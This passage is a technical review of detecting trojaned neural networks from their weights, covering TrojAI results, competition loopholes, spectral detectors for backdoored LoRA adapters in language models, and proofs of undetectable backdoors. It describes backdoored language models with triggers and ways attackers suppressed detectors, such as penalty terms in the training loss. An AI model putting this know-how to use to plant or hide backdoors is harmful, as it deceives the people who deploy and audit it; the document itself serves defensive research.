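Reese and colleagues took three TrojAI rounds of image classification, round 2 (August 2020), round 3 (December 2020) and round 4 (February 2021), and ran the detectors from each on the networks of the other two. This experiment comes closest to a test on another generator in TrojAI's final report. Most detectors that had done well in their own round did worse in the others. For example, a team from ARM and the University of California San Diego did well on round 3 and poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Fields belonged to this team, but the report does not specify whether these entries used the row test.

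A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did best. Its round 2 detectors generalized slightly to round 3 and hardly at all to round 4. Several of its round 3 detectors also did well on round 2, but none did well on round 4. Some of its round 4 detectors did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably well on round 3, which Reese and colleagues count as progress towards general detectors. But by then the team had more varied networks to learn from, including those from earlier rounds, so the result shows that its detectors could cover several known collections but not how they would do on a new one.

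The losses are also hard to attribute to artifacts. Reese and colleagues measured them by cross-entropy rather than AUC, so some detectors may have ranked the networks well but given poorly calibrated probabilities. All three collections came from the same organisers, so an artifact common to all of them would have helped a detector in every round. The experiment covered trigger inversion as well as weight analysis, so its results don't isolate how well weight features transfer.

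### Accuracy and training settings

NIST researchers compared detectors' mistakes with records of how each network was made, to find the conditions under which detectors succeed. They normally included only detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict whether it would classify a network correctly, based on settings such as the learning rate, architecture and trigger size. They then calculated each setting's Shapley value, which is its contribution to the tree's prediction, averaged over every possible order of adding the settings.

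In round 10, which used object detectors, the number of training epochs affected trojan detection accuracy most. The trojan detectors correctly classified 94% of the networks trained for fewer than four epochs and 75% of the rest. A list in the same section includes training epochs among the settings with no effect, but the detailed table and the written conclusion both contradict it. Accuracy was 92% for batch sizes of up to four and 81% for larger ones. It was 68% for the lowest learning rates and 85% for higher ones. Architecture made almost no difference.

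Training length also mattered in other rounds, but not always in the same direction:

| Round | Cut-off in epochs | Accuracy below the cut-off | Accuracy at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: sentiment of reviews | 94 | 89% | 81% |
| 9: three language tasks | 26 | 84% | 97% |
| 10: object detection | 4 | 94% | 75% |
| 13: object detection | 51 | 82% | 76% |
| 22: Windows malware | 5 | 54% | 58% |

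In round 4, detectors again did worse on networks that had trained for fewer epochs, while in round 7 the number of epochs made no difference. The results therefore do not suggest a single artifact common to all rounds, though each round could still have had its own.

The published margins of error are too narrow, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In round 10, the 94% accuracy has a margin of ±0.7 points, based on 4,620 predictions, but those predictions came from 70 detectors run on the same 66 networks. If all the detectors made the same mistakes, the margin would be about ±6 points, and about ±10 for the 78 networks with longer training. The 20-point gap is still larger than these wider margins would explain. The result for low learning rates is much less certain, because it comes from only 16 networks and its margin could be as wide as ±23 points. In round 9, the group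 with 97% accuracy seems to have contained only three networks. The researchers also appear to have chosen the cut-offs after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate differences.

Even a real difference in accuracy would not prove that a detector used training length as a cue. The round 10 figures combine clean and trojaned networks. If 60 of the 66 networks with short training were clean, a detector that called all 66 clean would be 91% accurate in that group without using any trojan signal. But short training might also make trojans easier to find, which would produce the same high accuracy without any artifact. Calculating the AUC separately for short and long training would help distinguish these explanations, because a detector that relied only on training length would have an AUC near 0.5 within a group of equal training length.

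In Round 22, the five detectors selected under relaxed thresholds classified about 55% of the networks correctly overall, but their accuracy was about 83% on trojaned networks and only 28% on clean ones. At a threshold of 0.5, they labeled most networks of both kinds as trojaned.

### What the averages conceal

Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors are often insensitive to architecture, which holds for many of the pooled results but not for every team. In round 11, detectors from the Perspecta and Indiana University team, whose weight-statistics pipeline the report describes, correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 networks and 67% of the MobileNets. The ICSI team's detectors correctly classified 88% and 77%. In round 15, on question-answering networks, the pooled accuracy was 94% for MobileBERT and 74% for TinyRoBERTa. A buyer who relied on the average accuracy would underestimate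 the risk for some architectures.

The two malware rounds show that a smaller effect can reverse from one round to the next. In the PDF round, detectors scored 94% on networks with the tanh activation function and 85% on the others. In the Android round, they scored 86% on tanh networks and 91% on the others. Each round had only 120 networks, so both differences could be due to chance if the detectors tended to make the same mistakes.

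Accuracy varied more consistently with the number of classes. In round 11, it was 76% on networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on the rest. In round 13, it was 73% with fewer than six classes and 83% with more. This fits the argument that trojans are harder to detect in networks with spare capacity, since having fewer classes makes the task simpler and leaves more capacity unused. But the figures combine results from weight analysis and trigger inversion, and networks with fewer classes may have differed in other ways, such as how long they were trained.

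The most direct evidence on weight statistics comes from round 13. The ICSI team's detectors missed the usual threshold, so the NIST researchers relaxed it to include three of them, which had an average AUC of 0.72. Their accuracy depended on the source of the background images, including street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. It also depended on the trigger's minimum size, number of sides and colour, particularly whether the polygon was grey. The accuracy of the best team's detectors barely depended on these settings.

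Trigger colour is a property of the trojan, and some colours may leave weaker traces in the weights, so the dependence on colour doesn't by itself suggest an artifact. The dependence on background images is more worrying, because backgrounds are not part of the trojan. The detectors may have treated the effects of certain images as signs of a trojan, or they may only have had too few examples of networks trained on those images. The plots show how much a setting mattered but not whether it caused missed trojans or false alarms.

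The ICSI detectors were also sensitive to the share of training images with harmless "spurious" triggers. If a larger share caused more false alarms on clean networks, the detectors would have been responding partly to the polygons themselves. In round 10, by contrast, spurious triggers made no difference to the pooled detectors, which is some evidence that most of the good detectors there did not just recognise networks exposed to trigger shapes.

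### Limits of the sensitivity analysis

The decision trees only approximate the detectors. Reese and colleagues trust them because they reproduced the detectors' results with F1 scores of 95% or more in most rounds (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found). But the researchers put no limit on the trees' depth and calculated the scores on data that included the training examples. A deep tree with 40 settings to choose from can memorise most of 144 networks. In round 16, which had only seven usable settings, the score dropped to 53%. The high scores in other rounds may therefore reflect memorisation as well as real relationships.

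Another problem is that the analysis used only about 300 of the roughly 900 million different networks that the controllable settings in round 4 allowed. The small sample matters more because some settings were badly unbalanced. For example, few networks in the round had high probabilities of simulated fog or rain in their images. The researchers considered training extra networks to fill such gaps, but even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

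Several of the most influential variables, including a network's final accuracy and the number of epochs it needed, were results of training rather than settings. A difficult dataset could both lengthen training and make the trojan harder to find, and then changing the number of epochs alone would have no effect on detection. Detectors did worse on low-accuracy networks in round 10 but on high-accuracy networks in rounds 11 and 13. A controlled experiment would hold the dataset fixed and vary only the length of training in both groups.

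The researchers also left out rounds that detectors had solved too quickly, because they considered them less challenging. That is reasonable for studying what makes detection difficult, but artifacts are most likely in easily solved rounds. The analysis omits Round 14, the first lava round, on which weight statistics and linear classifiers both scored 0.99 or better. The sensitivity results therefore provide little evidence about whether the best scores for weight features came from trojans.

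### Wrong labels and overlooked clues

According to NIST, a software bug in the first round of TrojAI left four networks labeled as trojaned even though they had no trigger, two in the training set and two in the test set. That was too few to affect the results much.

Round 5, a collection of networks that judge whether a review is positive, had a more serious fault. NIST reports that a file-packaging error left some nominally clean networks with a trigger. It lists 158 of them in the training set, or 19% of the 828 networks labelled clean. The notice for *trojan detection software challenge round 5 holdout dataset* reports the same fault. NIST recommends using the similar networks of round 6 instead. Reese and colleagues excluded round 5 from the sensitivity analysis because of the contamination and because teams solved it immediately.

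Contamination on this scale makes good detectors look worse than they are. A detector that gave every network with a trigger the same high score and every other network the same low score would have an AUC of only 0.90 on the training set, because 158 of its detections would be counted as false alarms. Its cross-entropy could not fall below about 0.26, even with ideal probabilities.

The results on the round 5 test set were better than that. The best entry had a cross-entropy of 0.252, and a combination of several teams' entries reached 0.134. The test set may have been less contaminated than the training set, or not contaminated at all. Alternatively, the detectors may have distinguished the contaminated networks from the deliberately trojaned ones, which would mean they used some feature besides the presence of a trigger. Corrected labels for the test set would show which explanation is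 right.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 had a different fault. That July, co-organiser Mantas Mazeika announced in *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (mmazeika, 2022) that a participant had found a loophole in the validation networks. The post doesn't describe the loophole, but the new rules banned features such as differences in Python classes and a counter called `num_batches_tracked`. Batch normalisation layers use this counter to record how many batches they have processed in training. If trojaned networks had received extra training, the counter could distinguish them from clean ones without any analysis of the weights.

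The organisers replaced the validation set and deleted the old scores. A baseline detector's AUC was 9 points lower on the new set, which they attributed to random variation in the attacks. Chance alone would not usually produce so large a difference between two sets of 1,000 networks, so the sets may also have differed in some other way.

The new rules explicitly allowed every feature derived from trained parameters. This makes sense for a competition because organisers need a rule they can enforce, but it does not separate trojan signals from artifacts. If extra training makes the weights larger, a detector that measures their norm may recover much the same information as the banned counter.

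### Trojans made to resemble clean networks

The challenge's organisers tried to remove easy statistical clues. When Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned clean networks to insert the trojans, they added loss terms that kept each network similar to clean ones. They also trained each network to respond only to its exact trigger and to behave normally on similar patterns. Each network had its own random trigger pattern and target class, and patch triggers varied in size and position, so a detector could not succeed by recognising one patch or one favoured class.

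These measures were effective against existing detectors, three of which had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74 on the main test set. But the two best entries scored above 0.999, and the winning team's relied largely on simple layer statistics. In a final round, the organisers made 1,000 digit classifiers and trojaned half of them with a method that another team had designed to evade detection. The established detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, while two teams scored 1.00.

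Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that it may be difficult to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters. The results do show that trojans which evade some detectors can be obvious to others. But the paper doesn't describe giving the clean networks a matching period of fine-tuning, so the mark could come from the trojan, the extra training or the terms that kept the networks similar. For instance, a penalty that holds weights close to typical values might make them unusually uniform, which a standard deviation would reveal. Giving the clean networks the same fine-tuning, including the similarity terms, would help identify the cause.

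The track for designing evasive trojans also had a flaw. It ranked entries by how far they lowered the AUC of three known detectors, so teams had an incentive to push it below 0.5. But reversing the scores of a detector with an AUC of 0.3 gives an AUC of 0.7, because the detector's features still separate trojaned networks from clean ones, in the opposite direction. However, the best entries reduced one detector to chance even though it had been trained on networks from those entries, which shows that the particular signal a detector uses can be removed.

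### Natural trojans

A clean network may have a weakness that resembles a trojan. Reese and colleagues describe a network that learns to associate sports fields with schools in aerial photographs. It might then classify a military base with a football pitch as a school. An opponent could exploit this by building a pitch, although nobody tampered with the network. The report calls such weaknesses natural trojans or, to avoid implying intent, natural vulnerabilities.

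One way to measure them is to compare error rates while holding the true class fixed. If the network is wrong about a share $p$ of $n$ images with a certain attribute and a share $p'$ of $n'$ images without it, the score is

$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}$$

where $p^*$ is the error rate for all the images together. With 40 errors on 200 bases that have a pitch and 10 errors on 200 that do not, $S$ is about 4.5, far more than chance would usually produce. The proposed score for a whole network is the largest $S$ over all attributes and classes. This has to take account of how many combinations it covers, because 1,000 independent comparisons would typically produce a maximum of about 3.2 in a network without any weakness.

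Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for natural vulnerabilities among clean networks that the best detectors from at least half the teams had misclassified as trojaned. In the first 12 rounds, these networks made up 1% to 14% of the clean test networks. The researchers compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean networks from the same round. The misclassified networks tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. In some rounds, they also came disproportionately from one or two datasets.

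The evidence from single rounds is weak. In round 4, only six networks qualified, and the strength of adversarial training was the only setting that stood out at the 95% level. Among 20 unrelated settings tested at that level, one would stand out by chance on average. The same setting stood out in round 5, which makes the link more credible, but that round has the contamination problem. It had the most suspected false alarms, 36 among 252 clean networks, and half of those alarms came from one dataset of grocery reviews. If the test set was contaminated like the others, some of the alarms may have been correct.

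A separate analysis used software that searches observational data for possible causes. It linked adversarial training to how well the best detectors recognised trojaned networks in rounds 4 and 6, though the link could also come from an unmeasured factor. Adversarial training was meant to help the networks train well, and the organisers had not intended any connection with the trojans. NIST's sensitivity analysis found no effect of adversarial training on the pooled detectors in round 6. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the other analysis used only trojaned networks and gave most weight to the best entry.

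The laboratory also tested whether clean networks have accidental triggers. For the traffic-sign networks of round 11, the researchers used gradients to design patches that make a network misclassify signs. The most relevant patches covered 5–15% of the sign, like the real polygon triggers. Some worked on more than 80% of images, but only in trojaned networks, and many of these were rediscoveries of the deliberate trigger. Among patches for classes that the trojan affected, 73% led to the same wrong label as the real trigger. After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with the trojan, success rates were similar in clean and trojaned networks. None of the remaining small patches worked on more than 80% of images, whereas the deliberate triggers nearly always worked.

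The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort TrojAI's scores. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that accidental triggers of this kind were less reliable than deliberate ones. Round 11 was poorly suited to studying false alarms, because only one of its 108 clean networks was flagged as trojaned by at least half the teams. A more useful test would take round 9 or 10, where about a tenth of the clean networks caused widespread false alarms, and compare patches on those networks with patches on the other clean networks.

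Natural vulnerabilities can cause weight-based detectors to flag clean networks. If a clean network depends heavily on one small feature, its weights may resemble those of a trojaned network. Flagging it would be a false alarm about tampering, but could still point to a weakness that an attacker might exploit.

### Trojans that seldom work

Networks with weak trojans, whose triggers rarely work, offer another way to test what a detector responds to. A signal should fade in these networks if it comes from the trojan's working mechanism, but remain if it comes from how the trojaned group was produced. Weak trojans can also be dangerous, because an attacker who can try many times may need to succeed only occasionally.

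TrojAI's organisers rejected some of the networks they trained for round 15 because the trojan worked too poorly. The round required an F1 score of more than 0.75 on triggered questions, and most of the rejected networks scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Reese and colleagues ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these networks and the round's original clean ones. The median loss of AUC was less than 0.05.

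They conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to strong trojans. The detectors could still have relied on an artifact, because the rejected networks came from the same recipe as the successful ones, and a detector that recognised the recipe would work on both. Alternatively, poisoning may leave traces in the weights before the trojan becomes reliable. The rejected trojaned networks were also compared with clean ones that had passed the organisers' checks, so general differences in quality could have helped the detectors. NIST later published a collection of the programme's leftover networks, including some that had missed the criteria for accuracy or attack success, and warned that they might be poorly trained.

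The language-model round of April 2024 gave a different result. To be included, a network needed an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger, and the researchers found 12 rejected networks whose triggers all fell short. Four detectors had perfect AUCs on the original test set, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. Failing in this way makes a detector less useful for finding weak trojans, but it is some evidence that the detector had been responding to the trojan's effect and not just to the recipe. The individual scores are uncertain because there were only 12 such networks.

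A better-controlled experiment would train every network with the same recipe and vary only how well the trojan works. It would include clean networks trained on triggered examples with correct labels. If detector scores started at the clean networks' level and rose with the attack success rate, that would be strong evidence of a trojan signal. If scores jumped between the clean networks and even the weakest trojans, that would suggest either an artifact or an effect of poisoning that appears before the trojan works well.

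### Signals and the checks behind them

The table lists the main signals and their results on the four checks. High scores on hidden networks from the same generator do not count as a pass. The row test does not learn from example trojans, so every trigger is new to it. Fields and colleagues applied it to more than 700 networks with six types of trigger. It has also been tested on other people's networks, with mixed results.

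| Signal | Passed | Failed or doubtful | Not yet reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying row average in the final layer | Unfamiliar triggers; other people's GoogLeNet and ResNet-18 networks | Other people's VGG-16 and PreactResNet-18 networks; separately trained final layers | Clean networks trained on triggered images with correct labels |
| Unusually high channel norms | None of the four, though zeroing the channels disabled several kinds of trojan | One threshold does not suit all architectures | Any comparison between clean and trojaned networks |
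| Layer statistics and spectra, ICSI team | None of the four | Accuracy varied with background images and harmless triggers in round 13 | Matched training length; the same fine-tuning for clean networks; another generator |
| Layer statistics, 2022 challenge | None of the four | Trojaned networks had fine-tuning that may account for the signal | The same fine-tuning for clean networks; another generator |
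| Linear classifier on sorted weights | Unfamiliar triggers on small clothing images | Near chance on the more varied networks of round 13 | Clean networks trained on triggered images with correct labels; another generator |
| Independent vector analysis of weights | None of the four | The digit networks all had the same trigger and target | All four checks |
| Pieces and loops in neuron correlations | None of the four | Weaker on TrojAI's DenseNet networks, even after retraining the detector | Clean networks trained on triggered images with correct labels; transfer to another generator without retraining |

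## Weight spectra of fine-tuned language models

In TrojAI's language-model round of October 2024, submitted detectors of all kinds scored AUCs below 0.6. Their cross-entropies were above 1.0, which is worse than always giving a trojan probability of 0.5. Four detectors had achieved perfect AUCs in the April 2024 round, but that round had too few training models (12) to show how much trojans vary.

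Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis becomes much less accurate on large, complex networks because trojan signatures become statistically insignificant there. The October scores are not a test of this explanation because they also cover methods that run the model. Those methods have a separate problem with language, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

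Detecting a trojan is easier when the buyer trusts the public model that the supplier fine-tuned (the base model), because only the changes from fine-tuning are then suspect.

### Subtracting the base model

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones leaves a difference matrix, $\Delta W$. A small example shows why its spectrum can be more informative than that of the full matrix:

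$$W_{\text{base}}=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{\text{tuned}}=\begin{pmatrix}10.3&0.1\\-0.1&4.7\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1\\-0.1&-0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

Here, fine-tuning added a trojan response of strength 0.4 to the input pattern $(1,1)$ and an ordinary task response of strength 0.2 to $(1,-1)$. The singular values of the full matrix moved from 10 and 5 to 10.3 and 4.7, and its top input direction stayed almost exactly $(1,0)$, neither of which suggests a trojan. The singular values of $\Delta W$, however, are 0.4 and 0.2, and its top input direction is $(1,1)$, the trojan's pattern.

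In a large matrix, subtracting the base model's weights also removes most of the random background that can hide a weak rank-one change, but it leaves in what the model learned from its ordinary task. If that task had added a response of strength 0.8, the trojan would have ranked second. The baseline for a difference matrix therefore has to come from clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

Many suppliers distribute only the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base model and trains an update $\Delta W=BA$, where the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 2048×2048 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries instead of 4.2 million, so the resulting file, called an adapter, is easy to share. $\Delta W$ then has at most 16 non-zero singular values, and a trojan has to share those 16 directions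 with the ordinary task. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged, so features computed from the product are more reliable than features computed from the separate factors.

Huster and colleagues had already found that subtraction helped detect trojans in smaller question-answering networks. Hussain and colleagues examined the fine-tuned weights of language models of code without subtraction and found no trojan signature.

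### Directions that respond to a trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested whether the leading singular vectors of the difference correspond to trojans. They used the output matrices of attention and the MLP (the part that processes each word or word fragment separately) in each layer. From each difference matrix, they kept the 20 output directions with the largest singular values.

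The monitor gets its directions from the weights, but it tests inputs while the model runs. It measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values in ordinary conversations. It flags any input that produces a value outside this range. For $t$ directions, Zhong and Raghunathan prove that the false-positive rate after $n$ ordinary inputs is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take about 256,000 ordinary inputs.

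The trojaned models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned 45 of them, 15 for each of three trigger types. They also used ten models from other researchers, five trained with LoRA and five with poisoned reinforcement learning. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions in the fully fine-tuned groups, 99.8% in the reinforcement-learning group and 100% in four of the five LoRA models. It wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations.

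The researchers' stated range of 93% to 100% excludes the fifth LoRA model, in which the method flagged only 67%. They suspect that this model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations and so widened the range of values that counted as normal. The method did much better in a repeat with other trigger words.

Generation artifacts are less of a concern here than in most trojan experiments because the same model processes the triggered and the ordinary prompts. A detector could still react to the harmful requests that accompanied the triggers instead of the triggers themselves. In a closer study of one reinforcement-learning model, however, a single direction separated harmful prompts with the trigger from harmful prompts without it, so it did respond to the trigger. That direction ranked twelfth in its matrix, so a trojan can be prominent in the spectrum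 without being at the top.

Two comparisons support taking directions from the weight difference between the fine-tuned and base models. On the five reinforcement-learning models, a baseline that used only the distance between the base and fine-tuned models' activations caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-positive rate, while the monitor caught at least 98.7% on each model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others.

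An operator can use the method to detect when an input has set off something unusual, but a buyer can't use it to determine whether a model has a trojan, because clean fine-tuning also produces prominent directions. The researchers ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model describe what activated each direction most strongly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions involved emojis, and the model did use emojis more often than the other two. This kind of audit can find a trojan only if the conversations happen to include its trigger.

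### Spectral features of LoRA adapters

A verdict from the weights alone requires comparing one update with many others. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a detector that learns from the adapter parameters themselves, while Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a short list of features. They examine the updates to the four attention matrices of one layer and compute five numbers for each:

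- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values
- the spectral entropy, calculated from these shares instead of from squared singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries

For the small difference matrix above, the share is 0.67 and the entropy is 0.64. A logistic regression combines the 20 features.

The researchers trained one detector each for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters per base model. They then tested each detector on 50 new adapters of each kind, and all 300 verdicts were correct. Because each detector was tested on only 50 clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

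All the adapters in the main test had rank 16, but it is unclear how well the two groups matched in other ways. The clean adapters were trained on eight datasets, covering tasks from mathematics to coding. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not specify which ordinary data the trojaned adapters were trained on, or give the learning rate and training length for either group. If every trojaned adapter was trained on the same dataset, the detector could have relied partly on that. The same two triggers, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", appeared in both training and testing, so the result does not show whether the detector would work on unfamiliar triggers. The adapters appear to have changed only the layer under examination, in which case the whole trojan would have to fit in four matrices.

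*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) shows that an adapter's spectrum can strongly reflect how the adapter was trained. Among 38 adapters, a classifier using spectral features identified the training objective with an AUC of 1.00 when all the adapters came from one training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On adapters made by another method, the same classifier had an AUC of 0.00, meaning it still separated the groups perfectly but ranked them in reverse. A trojan detector could fail in the same way on adapters made by an unfamiliar training method, though this experiment did not test for trojans.

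Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found some direct evidence of the trojan in their adapters. For Llama, they translated the top output direction of one attention update into vocabulary and looked among the top 20 words for any related to "HACK", the attacker's chosen output. A rank of 21 meant that no such word appeared. The average rank was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.4 with 1% of the training data poisoned, 9.6 with 3% and 4.8 with 5%. The spectrum therefore often contained the trojan's output at 3% and 5%, but rarely at 1%. The detector still made no mistakes on a test set that covered the same range of rates, so it must have used some other feature of the weakly poisoned adapters, either a subtler effect of the trojan or a difference in how the clean and poisoned adapters were made.

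### A signal that appears before the trojan works

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a more closely matched experiment. Every adapter in the main test was trained to make Qwen 2.5 1.5B recognise prompt injections, which are instructions that try to hijack an AI system. All had rank 16 and were trained for 200 steps on the same 546 ordinary examples. The trojaned adapters' training data also included 15 to 24 injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign".

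Each adapter changed 196 matrices. The best feature was the standard deviation of their Frobenius norms, adjusted for matrix size. It perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 trojaned ones. This separation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the highest clean value was only 1% below the lowest trojaned one. A threshold set at the highest of four clean values is also unreliable, because a fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

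Additional adapters trained on fewer or more poisoned examples show that this feature does not vary consistently with how well the trojan works. The rows for 0, 15 and 20 examples cover four adapters each, and the other rows cover one each.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Spread of norms (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 2% | 1.02–1.05 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.11 |
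| 15 | About 30% | 1.07–1.09 |
| 20 | About 70% | 1.08–1.09 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.13 |

The adapters with 5 and 10 poisoned examples had no working trojan, but their spread was about as high as that of the adapter with 25, whose trojan always worked. The spread therefore seems to depend on the poisoned examples rather than on whether the trojan works. The labels of these examples contradict the others, so fitting them probably takes extra changes to the weights. A clean adapter trained on a few mislabelled examples might have a similar spread. Detecting a failed poisoning attempt would still be useful, but it is not the same as detecting a trojan.

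Of the three kinds of MLP matrix, the "gate" matrices changed most, but the "down" matrices mattered most to the trojan. The gate matrices grew by 2.9% on average and the down matrices by 1.9%. In one trojaned adapter, replacing the outputs of the down matrices in four neighbouring layers with those of a clean adapter cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the outputs of the gate matrices cut it to 10% at best.

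### Larger models and other ranks

The same source gives results for other base models and ranks. The table shows the AUC of three features. Trojaned adapters tended to have larger norms and lower spectral entropy.

| Base model | Rank | Clean / trojaned adapters | Spread of norms | Average norm | Average spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
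| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 4 / 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 4 / 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 3 / 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The 7B result is the most direct evidence for Reese and colleagues' explanation. The trojans worked better in the larger model, with an average attack success rate of 96% from 15 poisoned examples, compared with about 30% at 1.5B. But the 7B adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples had the same average spread of norms as the clean ones. Poisoning raised the spread by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters at 1.5B, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation at 7B. Most of the variation at 7B came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples. None of the 19 features in the study had an AUC above 0.70.

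These results cover only one 7B model, and 19 simple summaries do not capture everything in its weights. Comparing adapters that share a seed would remove much of the noise, but a buyer would rarely know the seed.

The perfect scores on three clean and three trojaned adapters are weak evidence, because about two of 19 independent, meaningless features would separate groups this small perfectly by chance. On Llama, the spread of norms was nearly useless, while four other features separated clean from trojaned adapters perfectly, so someone with an unfamiliar base model would not have known in advance which feature to use.

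Thresholds did not transfer between ranks either. The rank-16 threshold would have missed all three trojaned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. This problem is easy to fix because an adapter's configuration file normally includes its rank.

The two adapter studies disagree about which features work. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, norms were among the weakest features, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65, while measures of concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83. In the 1.5B experiment, norms were the best features and some measures of concentration scored as low as 0.52. Differences in the data could explain part of the disagreement. A 1% difference in norm can be visible when every adapter learns the same task, but variation among eight tasks would hide it. The trojans also differed, with one producing a fixed word and the other changing a label.

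### Comparing a model with clean fine-tunes

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which ranks the tokens (words and word fragments) in a model's vocabulary, scores each token by how strongly a difference matrix acts on it. It subtracts a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect and calculates

$$\sigma(k)=\lVert\Delta W\,x_k\rVert,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

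Here $x_k$ is the typical input that token $k$ produces at that layer, measured by running the trusted base model. The mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ come from differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes.

The second step is essential because fine-tunes of one base model tend to change in similar directions. The raw scores $\sigma(k)$ of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. A token that scores 0.20 when clean models average 0.05 is far more suspicious than one that scores 0.40 when they average 0.38. If the standard deviation is 0.02 for both tokens, the first score is 7.5 standard deviations above the clean average and the second is only 1. In a test on three trojaned models, the standardised score ranked part of the trigger first every time, and the raw score never did.

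The trojaned models in this study learned to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. The training data also paired five decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", with correct answers, to show that the method did more than recognise an unusual phrase. This is a better control than the adapter studies had, but it is imperfect because each word of the trigger also appeared in two decoys, so the model saw those words more often than words that appeared only in a decoy.

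Results from the method's development help separate the effect of the trojan from that of exposure to the trigger phrase. With the base model as the reference, the trigger word "protocol" had raw ranks of 1, 3 and 5 out of 49,152 tokens in three trojaned models. It ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune and 107th in an "honest twin", presumably a model that saw the same phrases with correct answers. Exposure to the phrase thus accounts for most of the rise, and the trojan for the remaining rise from 107th to the top five. In another test, the method found a trigger word in all six models when it used an ordinary clean reference, but in only four when it used a "prefix-aware" one. In the other two, it chose a word from a decoy.

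The same score can also be used to detect whether a model has a trojan at all, by comparing the model's highest score with those of clean models. Training length could affect that comparison, because the trojaned models were trained on 12 examples per fact and the clean ones on 8. The rescaling that removed false alarms at a low learning rate also corrects for an overall difference in size here, but longer training may have other effects too.

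A high score does not show where the trojan operates. Restoring all the examined weights to their base values left the attack success rate at 97%. The trigger still ranked first in one model whose trojan had stopped working. An attacker can also suppress the score by adding it to the training loss as a penalty. This defeated the method on two trigger designs at all four penalty strengths without reducing the attack success rate or clean accuracy, although the trigger still ranked first in some individual groups of matrices.

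The models in the main tests had at most 0.5 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, the study reports only raw scores, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Raw scores also failed on GPT-2-medium, but standardising them ranked a trigger word first in all three models, so standardised scores might still work at 1.5 billion.

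## Theoretical limits on detection from parameters

When an attacker trains a network to keep one feature of its weights normal, the defender can test another. Experiments cannot establish whether there is always a feature that reveals the trojan, because each experiment tests only particular features. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some kinds of network can be trojaned so that no such feature exists, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

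### What counts as undetectable

The definition of an undetectable trojan compares two training procedures. The honest procedure trains a network in an agreed way. The attacker's procedure returns a network and a secret key, and anyone with the key can flip the network's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the networks produced by the two procedures. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

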